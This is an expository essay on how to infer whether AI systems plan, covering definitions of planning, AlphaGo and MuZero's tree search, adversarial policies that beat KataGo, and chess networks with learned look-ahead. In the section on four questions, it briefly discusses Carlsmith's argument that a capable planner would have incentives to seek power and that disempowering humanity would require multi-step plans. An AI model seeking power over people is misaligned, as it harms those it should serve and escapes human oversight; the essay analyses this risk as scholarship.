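# Inferring planning ability in AI systems from their algorithm, training and behaviour

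## What planning is, and three kinds of evidence for it

Planning is choosing what to do now by considering what will follow from it. People plan when they book a journey or think through a chess move, and computer scientists have been writing programs that plan for about as long as artificial intelligence has been a field. It is hard to judge whether a particular AI system plans, and how far ahead, because any planning happens inside the system and an observer sees only its actions. Psychologists have the same problem with people. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues call planning "inherently unobservable" in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, and note that researchers mostly infer it by fitting a computational model to people's choices and checking how well the model predicts them.

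Two systems can act alike even though only one of them looks ahead, as a pair of experiments with rats illustrates. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with a poison that causes nausea, until those rats would no longer eat the pellets. When the lever came back, disconnected so that it delivered nothing, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them ill. Apparently they had combined two facts, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. This is the usual interpretation, though not every psychologist accepts it. A year later Adams gave one group of rats 100 rewarded presses and another group 500 before putting them off the pellets. The 100-press rats then pressed much less,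 while the 500-press rats carried on as before. Until the rats were put off the pellets, nobody could have told from their lever pressing which ones pressed to get pellets and which pressed out of habit.

### A train journey in the terms of reinforcement learning

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that adjusts a system's actions to increase its total reward over a whole episode. Reward is a number the system receives after each action. Suppose a machine has to get to another city by train. Its reward is −20 for buying a ticket, 100 for arriving, −50 for boarding without a ticket, because an inspector throws it off, and 0 for staying at home. The machine's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that it uses to pick an action in each situation.

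A policy that maximised only the next reward would never buy the ticket, since staying at home gives 0 and buying the ticket gives −20. Over the whole episode, though, buying gives a total of −20 + 100 = 80. The ticket has instrumental value, meaning that it is worth having because it makes a later goal reachable. In practice, researchers usually multiply a reward that lies *k* steps away by γ^*k*, where γ is a number just below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing.

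The machine could choose to buy the ticket in two ways. After enough trips, it may have a good value estimate for each action, which is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow: about 80 for buying and about −50 for boarding without a ticket. If it simply takes the action with the highest estimate, its choice is model-free, and it doesn't need to represent trains or inspectors. A model-based machine has a world model, which is whatever in a system represents which states follow from which actions. It uses the model to predict that buying a ticket and boarding leads to arrival and a reward of 80, while boarding without one leads to the inspector and −50, so it buys the ticket. Trying out sequences of actions in a model before taking one is called search. With *K* options at each of *N* steps, there are *K*^*N* sequences. Three options over ten steps already make 59,049, so practical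 search procedures try only a small, promising part of them.

Now suppose the reason for the trip disappears, so arriving earns nothing. Once the model-based machine's model includes this change, it calculates that the trip is worth −20 and stays at home. The model-free machine keeps buying tickets until enough wasted trips have lowered its estimates, much like the rats that had made 500 presses.

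### Four definitions that disagree

Is the model-free machine planning when it buys its ticket? That depends on whose definition one uses.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats long-term planning as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that are connected over time in pursuit of a goal, "and/or make predictions over a long time horizon". *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, adopts this definition for one of its five dimensions of agency, but replaces "designed/trained to" with "[able]" in the quotation. This small change matters because it shifts the question from what the makers intended to what the system can do.

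Dung also adds a lower threshold, by which any system with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value plans to a minimal degree. Beyond that, the further ahead a system can plan, the higher it scores. The idea that planning needs this sensitivity comes from the philosopher Patrick Butlin. Behaviour that serves later goals only because someone hard-wired it does not count towards agency. The ticket-buying habit easily meets the threshold.

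The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses a more demanding concept in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He defines "agentic planning" as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Producing a plan is not enough, so a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it does so to promote its own objectives. Carlsmith does not require a particular algorithm, but the system must work enough like this description for the description to predict its behaviour.

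Cognitive science has the definition of planning that is most specific about process. Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. This definition applies regardless of how the system acquired the ability.

This section uses the definitions to classify four systems. The first is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a search built on hand-coded chess knowledge. The second is AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft. The third is a language model of the 2021 kind, trained only to predict text, that writes a business plan. The fourth is a climate model that forecasts decades ahead.

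| System | Linked decisions or long-range prediction (Chan) | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value (Dung) | Executes plans made with a world model (Carlsmith) | Simulates outcomes, then chooses (cognitive science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AlphaStar | yes | yes | open | open |
| Plan-writing language model | doubtful | no | no | no |
| Climate model | yes | no | no | no |

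The verdicts on AlphaStar and the business plan in the Carlsmith column are Carlsmith's own. All the other verdicts in the table come from applying the wording strictly. Carlsmith grants that AlphaStar carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but leaves open whether it acts in light of anything like a representation of long-term consequences.

Most of the disagreement comes from using "planning" in two senses. Minimal planning, which is Dung's threshold, is a learned sensitivity to what will be useful later. Decision-time planning is predicting the consequences of possible actions and using those predictions to choose one. A system can have either without the other. The model-free ticket buyer has only minimal planning, and Deep Blue has only decision-time planning. Dung places decision-time planning at the high end of a separate dimension, "goal-directedness",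 so a system could score well on Dung's planning dimension without ever forecasting an outcome. Butlin (2023) holds that reinforcement learners which search forward in a model may even be said to act for reasons; Dung replies that such search amounts only to goal-directed control.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Dung names three ways to find out how a system scores on planning: knowing its algorithm, knowing how it was trained, and observing what it can do. The short passage treats these as alternatives, but they differ quite a lot in what they can prove.

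Dung's example of evidence from the algorithm is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Knowing that AlphaGo runs Monte Carlo simulations, which sample possible continuations of the game, "is sufficient to know that it has some planning abilities". For decision-time planning, this is about as strong as inferences from a procedure to a capacity get, because decision-time planning consists in running such a procedure. Search alone does not establish minimal planning, because Dung's threshold excludes systems that search without learning, such as Deep Blue. AlphaGo meets the threshold because it learned the networks that guide its search.

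The algorithm can also show that a system's planning is limited. Dung's negative example is a chatbot that cannot transfer knowledge gained in one dialogue to other interactions, which leaves its ability to plan over longer periods "severely constrained". The argument is that the system cannot make long plans because it lacks a component they need. This doesn't show that the chatbot cannot plan at all, since it may still plan within one conversation. Showing that from the algorithm would require ruling out planning everywhere in the system, which is hard for a neural network because training may have produced a search procedure that no programmer wrote.

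On training, Dung claims that reinforcement learning "typically" ensures sensitivity to instrumental relations, because it pushes a system towards the greatest cumulative reward. This is a generalisation about a training method, so it can fail for a particular system. For example, if the best immediate reward always lies on the way to the best total, a system can do perfectly well without learning anything about later rewards. Where the claim holds, it shows minimal planning but not decision-time planning, since a system could do just as well in training by using stored value estimates. Episode length and the discount γ limit how far ahead training rewards a system for looking, but the system may learn to look much less far ahead than that.

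A system's training might be evidence that it lacks planning ability. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, does not instil this sensitivity. Dung does not turn the argument into a test, and it seems weaker when the examples were produced by people who were planning.

The third kind of evidence is behaviour. Dung writes that a system "possesses long-term planning ability" if it consistently achieves its goals over long periods, at the expense of less important short-term goals. This is true almost by definition if planning is an ability to take linked decisions towards a distant goal. But if planning means decision-time planning, the observer has to guess what caused the success, and the cause may be habit instead, as with the rats.

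The case of a crow called Betty shows how guessing from behaviour that an animal is planning can go wrong. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) describes a 2002 study at Oxford in which Betty needed a hooked wire to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. When another crow flew off with the wire, Betty bent a straight one into a hook and got the food. She had never handled wire before, and the researchers thought that she might be using an understanding of hooks to plan a solution. But she sometimes bent the wire and then tried the unbent end, and in 2016 other researchers reported that crows of her species make hooked tools as part of their natural repertoire. This information about where the behaviour came from weakened the case for planning, though it remains unsettled whether the repertoire is a fixed routine or something more flexible. For an AI system, the equivalent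 would be information about its training.

Carefully designed tasks help distinguish model-based from model-free learning, though not as much as psychologists once hoped. In the "two-step task", a person makes two choices in a row. The first usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to another, and the person can win money after the second choice. Only a model-based learner can take into account whether a win came by the common route or the rare one. People turned out to use a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. Since then, Kuperwajs and colleagues report, some researchers have argued that more sophisticated model-free learning could produce the model-based pattern, and others that a planner with a mistaken idea of the task could look model-free. The second possibility is also one reason why failing a task is weak evidence against planning, since a system may plan and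 still fail because its world model is wrong.

Of Dung's three kinds of evidence, only behaviour could show directly that a system plans far ahead, but it is easy to measure how long a system keeps succeeding instead of how far ahead it plans. A system's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when it acts. A commuter who buys a ticket every morning gets to work for thirty years with a planning horizon of perhaps an hour. Dung's condition about short-term goals excludes the commuter, since it requires a system that plans over years to give up something now for something years away.

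### Four questions to put to any system

It is therefore better to ask whether a system plans at all, in which sense, how far ahead, and in what range of tasks, because the claim that it "plans" means little without these details.

Which sense of "planning" applies matters a great deal for the worry that advanced AI might seek power. Carlsmith argues that gaining and keeping power helps with many objectives, so a capable planner with an accurate model of the world would have an incentive to seek it. This argument works best for systems that choose actions by their predicted consequences. A system that relies only on values learned in training would presumably seek power mainly where something similar had been rewarded in training, which could still be bad.

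How far ahead a system plans is relevant to the same worry. Disempowering humanity would most likely take a plan with many steps, and Dung infers that a system unable to carry out long-term plans poses little risk of accumulating power for some further goal. Planning far ahead may also matter for moral status, meaning whether a system counts morally for its own sake. Arguably, death is bad partly because it frustrates long-term goals, and only a system that plans far ahead can have those. Dung does not commit to the view that agency is enough for moral status, and allows that a very good planner might have none.

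Planning systems also differ in how many domains their world models cover. Halina finds that AlphaGo's search resembles the mental scenario building that psychologists look for in crows and apes, but that its world model covers a single domain. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner, but not as a system that could seek power over people, because it models nothing outside the game of Go.

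## AlphaGo: planning read from a search algorithm

The company DeepMind wrote AlphaGo's search procedure by hand and published it, so anyone can check what the program does before it moves. AlphaGo plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They try to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a position allows about 250 legal moves and that a game lasts about 150 moves. This gives about 250^150 possible sequences, so a program that looks ahead has to choose which moves to try and when to stop following them.

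### How AlphaGo picks a move

Two neural networks do this narrowing. The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict the human expert's next move 57 per cent of the time. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. To get training data for it, DeepMind made a copy of the policy network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every move before the end. This stronger network then played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position out of each. (When DeepMind tried complete human games instead, the network memorised the results and did badly on new positions.)

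At its turn, AlphaGo combines the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts at the current position and branches with each move that the program tries. For every move in the tree AlphaGo stores a prior *P*, which is the policy network's probability for that move, a visit count *N*, and a value *Q*, which is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move. One simulation runs like this:

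1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program goes down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest *Q* plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the move collects visits.
2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the tree, once enough simulations have come this way, the program adds the next position. The policy network runs on it once and supplies priors for the moves there.
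3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the winner from the position at the edge. A much faster and cruder policy also plays the game out to the end for both sides, which is called a rollout. AlphaGo averages the estimate and the rollout's result with equal weight.
4. **Backup.** The average goes back up the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its *Q* changes to include the new result.

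AlphaGo repeats this until its time is up and then plays the move with the most visits. It doesn't choose the move with the highest *Q*, because one or two lucky results can give a move with few visits a high average.

The priors come from the policy network that imitates people, even though the copy trained further by reinforcement learning is stronger. AlphaGo played better that way. Silver and colleagues presume that human players spread their choices over several promising moves, which gives the search more moves to explore, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move.

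### A worked example

The search can overturn the policy network's preference, and a small example shows how. In AlphaGo's selection rule, the bonus is a constant times *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + visits), where "total visits" counts the simulations through all the moves at that position. To keep the arithmetic simple, set the constant to 1 and add 1 under the root, so that the priors already count on the first simulation:

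score = *Q* + *P* × √(1 + total visits) / (1 + visits)

Suppose there are only two moves, A and B. The policy network gives A a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.2, and every simulation through B returns 0.6. A move without visits has a *Q* of 0.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.42 | A |
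| 3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | A |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.94 | B |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.84 | B |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.80 | B |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.77 | B |

For the first three simulations, the high prior gives A the higher score. A's bonus falls with each visit, while B's grows because the total number of visits rises and B still has none. On the fourth simulation the program tries B, gets a value of 0.6, and keeps choosing B through the eighth. B then has five visits and A has three, so the program plays B. If the search continued, the tenth simulation would return to A, which would score 0.75 against B's 0.74. In a real search the returned values would also change, since each new visit to a move reaches positions further down the tree.

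### Halina's argument that this is mental scenario building

Halina argues that AlphaGo's search does what psychologists mean when they say that an animal builds a scenario in its mind. The comparison comes from experiments on insight, which test whether an animal can solve an unfamiliar problem without trial and error. In one, food hung from a raven's perch on a string too long to pull up in one go. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then suddenly pulled up a length, stood on the slack, reached down for the next length, and repeated this without a mistake until it had the food. Researchers who credit the bird with insight suppose that it had first run through these actions in its head, consciously or not. Others interpret the result differently, and the bird's behaviour alone can't show which interpretation is right.

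AlphaGo's code explicitly simulates games before each real move, so nobody has to guess whether it does. Trying a move in the search tree doesn't commit the program to playing it, and the simulations may reveal that the move loses. The search explores several lines of play, and a bonus for rarely visited moves leads it to try moves besides those the policy network rates most highly. AlphaGo can therefore evaluate a move in a given position without ever having made that move, in training or in a match. Halina adds that AlphaGo keeps searching if the most visited move at the end of a search doesn't also have the highest *Q*. This fits what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "Popperian creature", which tests its hypotheses internally before acting on them in the world.

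It is a good argument about the process, and it doesn't depend on AlphaGo having experiences. But Halina perhaps overstates the importance of the exploration bonus. The bonus is proportional to the prior, so the search rarely tries a move to which the policy network gives a very low probability. Under the simplified rule above, an untried move with a prior of 0.001 needs about 90,000 simulations before its bonus reaches 0.3. The search does explore moves beyond the policy network's top choices, but mostly ones that training has already made plausible.

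Halina's reservation is that the program's world model covers so little. Insight in animals is also supposed to need general knowledge, such as that a wire bends or that a box can hold a candle as well as tacks. AlphaGo's networks take in a 19 × 19 grid of features such as stone colours and adjacent empty points. They have learned which moves and positions are good in standard Go under Chinese rules, with 7.5 points to White for moving second. Human players can usually adapt to a variant after hearing the rules. In Tibetan Go a player gets extra points for holding all four corners, and in the Korean variant bangneki the loser pays a fixed stake for every ten points of the margin. Halina holds that either change is enough to defeat AlphaGo. The later program AlphaZero can learn chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm, but DeepMind has to train it afresh for each game, and nothing it learns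 in one carries over to another.

Bangneki is the more revealing variant because stones are still placed and captured in the same way. Only the value of the final outcomes changes, much as it did for the rats that no longer wanted their pellets. A programmer could put the new stakes into the part of AlphaGo that scores finished games, and the rollouts would reflect them at once. The value network would still estimate the chance of winning, whatever the margin, and the policy network would still propose moves suited to that aim. AlphaGo therefore plans with a model but evaluates much of what it finds using stored values, which need retraining when the goal changes.

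### Is knowing the algorithm enough?

Dung's claim that AlphaGo's simulations are enough to show some planning ability holds for decision-time planning, because only the simulated results changed the choice from A to B in the worked example. One can also read the program's predictions from the search tree. In an informal game against the European champion Fan Hui, the most visited line in the tree included the reply AlphaGo predicted. Fan Hui played a different move, but in his commentary afterwards he preferred the predicted one.

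However, the inference requires more than the name of the algorithm. The system has to run the simulations when it chooses an action. *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* (Hamrick, 2019) distinguishes decision-time planning from "background planning", in which a system uses a model only while learning a policy and then acts on the policy alone. A program could run billions of simulations in training and none in play. The system also has to run enough simulations to affect its choice. If the search in the worked example had stopped after three simulations, the program would have played A, as it would have with no search.

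AlphaGo's minimal planning, its learned sensitivity to instrumental value, is clearest in the value network. No move before the end of a game earns any reward, so a position is good only because it can lead to a win, and the value network learned to estimate how likely a win is. The network that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning takes no direct part in AlphaGo's play, but it supplied the games from which the value network learned. Someone who knew only that AlphaGo's training included reinforcement learning would therefore be right to infer that the system had this sensitivity, but wouldn't know which part of the system had it.

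The algorithm also does not determine how far ahead AlphaGo plans. Its rollouts run to the end of the game, which can be a hundred moves or more away, but the policy that plays them picks the expert's move only 24 per cent of the time. The distant part of a rollout is therefore only a rough sample of how the game might go. The search tree consists of better moves but is much shallower. Its depth depends on the time available and on how strongly the priors favour particular lines.

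AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games, shows that a program can search ahead and still miss important sequences of moves. Go has long capturing sequences called ladders, which can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports, as a surprising result, that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in its training, even though it had the exact rules and a working search from the start. Early in training, its network presumably gave too little weight to the right moves for the search to follow a ladder to the end.

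### How much the search contributes

AlphaGo Zero also makes it possible to measure what search adds to playing strength. Its single network gives both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner, and its search uses no rollouts. The program started from random play and trained by playing against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. After each batch of games, DeepMind adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's visit counts and its estimates closer to the actual winners. A better network improved the next search, which gave the network better moves to imitate.

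After 40 days of this training, Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament along with its bare network, which played the move it gave the highest probability. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search, while the bare network reached 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 points, the bare network should almost never win. Most of AlphaGo Zero's superiority over other players therefore depends on searching when it chooses a move.

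But the bare network still played well. It was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors. Earlier, in the original AlphaGo project, the policy network trained by reinforcement learning had won 85 per cent of its games without search against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Someone who saw only the games could not have told from the strength of play which side was looking ahead. The same problem arises in chess, where some networks play well without search.

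Even the bare network's play depends partly on planning, because the network learned by imitating the results of millions of searches. In Hamrick's terms this is background planning, since the search took place during training and the network now uses what it learned without searching.

### MuZero: searching in a learned model

AlphaGo Zero gets the rules of Go from its programmers, so every continuation in its search tree is legal. DeepMind removed this support in MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). One learned function turns what MuZero observes, such as a Go board or the screen of an Atari video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third gives move probabilities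 and a value for any hidden state. The tree search runs over these hidden states. MuZero receives a list of legal moves for the current position from its environment, but inside the tree it has no such list and no signal that the game has ended.

DeepMind trained MuZero's model only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities up to five steps ahead, so its hidden states didn't need to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero still slightly surpassed AlphaZero at Go, with a smaller network. It had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, but with searches of up to 10 seconds it performed as well as AlphaZero did using the true rules.

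According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a main lesson of MuZero is that a model can be useful for planning without predicting what the agent will see. Researchers have since extended the approach to environments with chance events and to more complicated sets of actions. MuZero is somewhat harder to judge from its algorithm than AlphaGo. The code still proves that the system searches, that its choice depends on the search, and that it predicts consequences, if "consequences" means future rewards and wins. But the search tree doesn't show which position the program predicts after its opponent's reply. Finding out what the model represents requires studying the trained network.

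How much search helps MuZero also varies a lot between games. In Go, longer searches kept making it stronger. Across 57 Atari games, they helped only slightly, and only up to about 100 simulations per move. MuZero played these games well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

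### MuZero with the search switched off

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) then compared versions of MuZero to find out what search contributed. They used eight tasks, including Go on a small 9 × 9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games, and Acrobot, in which the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum. They scored each version on a scale from 0, for a network with random weights, to 100, for the complete system.

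A version that never looked more than one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. Adding full search only to work out what the policy should learn raised this to 68.5, and adding it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7. A version with both reached 90.3, although it acted on its policy alone in the test. Searching during the test as well accounted for the remaining tenth or so, and only two of the eight tasks, Acrobot and 9 × 9 Go, benefited strongly from it.

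Judging by its algorithm, the complete MuZero does decision-time planning in all eight tasks, but in most of them it would have scored nearly as well without it. Go is an exception on both boards, which fits the large gap between AlphaGo Zero's two ratings. These results don't refute Dung, who claims only that the algorithm shows some ability to plan. They do show that a system can plan and succeed without succeeding because it plans. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments, even ones like Sokoban that seem to call for reasoning, may not test sophisticated reasoning very well.

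Their experiments also bear on Halina's point that simulation lets a system go beyond its past experience. They trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that, apparently because small errors in the model built up over long simulated sequences. The agents did better when they searched with a perfect simulator of the game, but still much worse than agents trained directly on the test mazes.

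In another test, the researchers replaced MuZero's search with one that tries every action in turn, regardless of the priors. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. They attribute this to value estimates that are unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes, which mislead a search that explores those actions. MuZero's own search works because the priors keep it close to actions the policy often takes. Its planning is therefore less flexible than the word "simulation" suggests, at least in these experiments, which trained agents on one task at a time in mostly predictable environments.

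### Weak opponents that beat a superhuman program

If a search depends so much on its networks, an opponent might be able to steer it into positions that the networks misjudge. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that this is possible in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their target was KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, which combines a network with tree search in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's own search could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

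The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which worked only when KataGo used little or no search. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second adversary found a much deeper weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounded it. KataGo did not defend the group until the adversary was one move from capturing it, and by then the game was lost.

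This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 95.7 per cent of games. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, the adversary won 72 per cent. Search clearly helps, but KataGo still lost most games with nearly 2,500 times as many visits.

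The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Human experts have learned its strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

None of this shows that KataGo doesn't plan. It has the exact rules, so its search always computes the next position correctly. But its network evaluates ring-shaped groups incorrectly, and this misleads the search, which uses the network to choose which lines to explore and to estimate their outcomes. The case also shows that strong play can be misleading evidence of what a system can foresee. KataGo's long record of success against very strong opponents suggested that it could foresee the capture of a large group a few moves away, yet it fell to an attack that human beginners can easily learn to defend against.

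From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The original adversary soon stopped winning, but adversaries with further training found new variants of the attack that worked. The researchers' own defence had nine rounds. In each, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. By the end KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but it still lost many games to the last one and to another trained separately.

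| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with early passing blocked | no search | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, with early passing blocked | 4,096 | 95.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
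| After the arms race, against its last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After the arms race, against a separate adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

The training helped somewhat, since the adversaries' win rates fell, and KataGo became harder to exploit when it searched more. But each time, a new adversary trained with fairly little compute could still beat it. One of these, which didn't use rings, got the December 2023 version to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. This worked in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits per move, even though KataGo's search applies that rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

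For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a vision transformer that they trained to professional strength. Ring attacks beat the new network too. As of mid-2024, none of the defences they had tried withstood a newly trained adversary. They now suspect that self-play itself contributes to the weakness, because a program that only meets opponents with the same blind spot gets little practice at exploiting it or defending against it.

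## Chess networks that play well without running a search

AlphaGo's code is enough to show that it plans, but a program might also plan without any search in its code. Chess is a good place to test this, because researchers have built networks that choose strong moves without searching, and have looked inside some of them for traces of future moves.

### Learning from Stockfish's scores

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to score chess moves. For the training data, they had the chess engine Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games, and expressed each result as a percentage chance of winning. This gave 15.3 billion scored moves, which would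 have taken one machine about 24 years to produce. The transformers learned to predict the score from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It doesn't work out which board a move leads to, so its choice is model-free. Another version applied each legal move and scored the resulting board, which amounts to looking one move ahead. It solved fewer puzzles, apparently because it was trained on far fewer examples.

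Ruoss and colleagues entered their network in a tournament with other programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero that normally combines a network with tree search.

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | no | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | 1,777 | 56.1% |
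| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training scores, so it should score about one point in twelve games against that version. The label "grandmaster" comes from the transformer's rating of 2,895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs on the same site was only 2,299, perhaps because people resign lost positions that programs play on. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the label. Online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

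Some of the network's weaknesses come from treating each position separately. It receives only the current board, so it can't detect when a third repetition is about to make the game a draw. It also has trouble finishing won games. The training data recorded every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so a mate in three scored no better than a mate in five. The network may start one winning line, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose. To reduce this problem on Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed with those scores, so the rated games involved some search.

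### What is left of a search in its result

Suppose White can win only by moving a knight to g6, where Black has to take it with a pawn and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Stockfish finds this by trying the moves, but it gives the network only a score for the knight move. Ruoss and colleagues sorted the scores into 128 bins, so each label carries at most seven bits and doesn't include the pawn or rook moves. Training adjusts the network until its scores match the labels, regardless of how the network computes those scores.

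Memorising positions would not have been enough to solve the puzzles, since only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions appear in the training data. The network may have learned many patterns, such as which sacrifices near a trapped king tend to work. It may also work out part of the sequence in its layers. Either would be consistent with the training labels. This transformer learned from another program's searches, whereas MuZero's policy learned from MuZero's own.

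A search can also run for longer on a hard position, whereas the network passes every position and move through the same layers once. Ruoss and colleagues thought that extra layers might give a network room for more steps of an internal search, so they compared small networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5 per cent with 8 layers, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. The improvement from 8 to 16 layers could have come from an internal search or from better pattern recognition.

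Giving search back to an engine shows how much its compressed policy leaves out. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is rated 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Miłosz and colleagues partly explain this problem for Leela's network, which learned to match how often a tree search visited each move. Its training games came from players that searched. Without search, the network plays less well and so reaches positions that those games rarely covered.

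Search also has weaknesses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, includes a position where their network finds the only drawing move by recognising a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break through. Top chess engines that use search can miss such ideas, presumably because looking further ahead only leads to more positions in which nothing has changed. So some good chess judgement doesn't come from following lines of play.

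### Future moves inside Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of Leela's policy network, with the search switched off, to test whether it follows lines of play. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine what it stores on a particular square. They counted in half-moves, so the first is the network's own move, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the network's next move.

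The study started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500. It dropped a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent, because simple rules of thumb might then be enough to solve it. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that Leela had a single line to predict.

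For each puzzle, they made a copy of the board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move but had little effect on the small network. They ran Leela on both boards. Then they copied Leela's numbers for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely Leela became to choose the right move.

The square where the third half-move would land mattered a great deal. In the knight sacrifice this is h4, where no rook stands yet. Replacing the numbers for the third half-move's square at layer 10 typically had an effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed square and the first move's landing square, replacing the numbers for the most influential other square would have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

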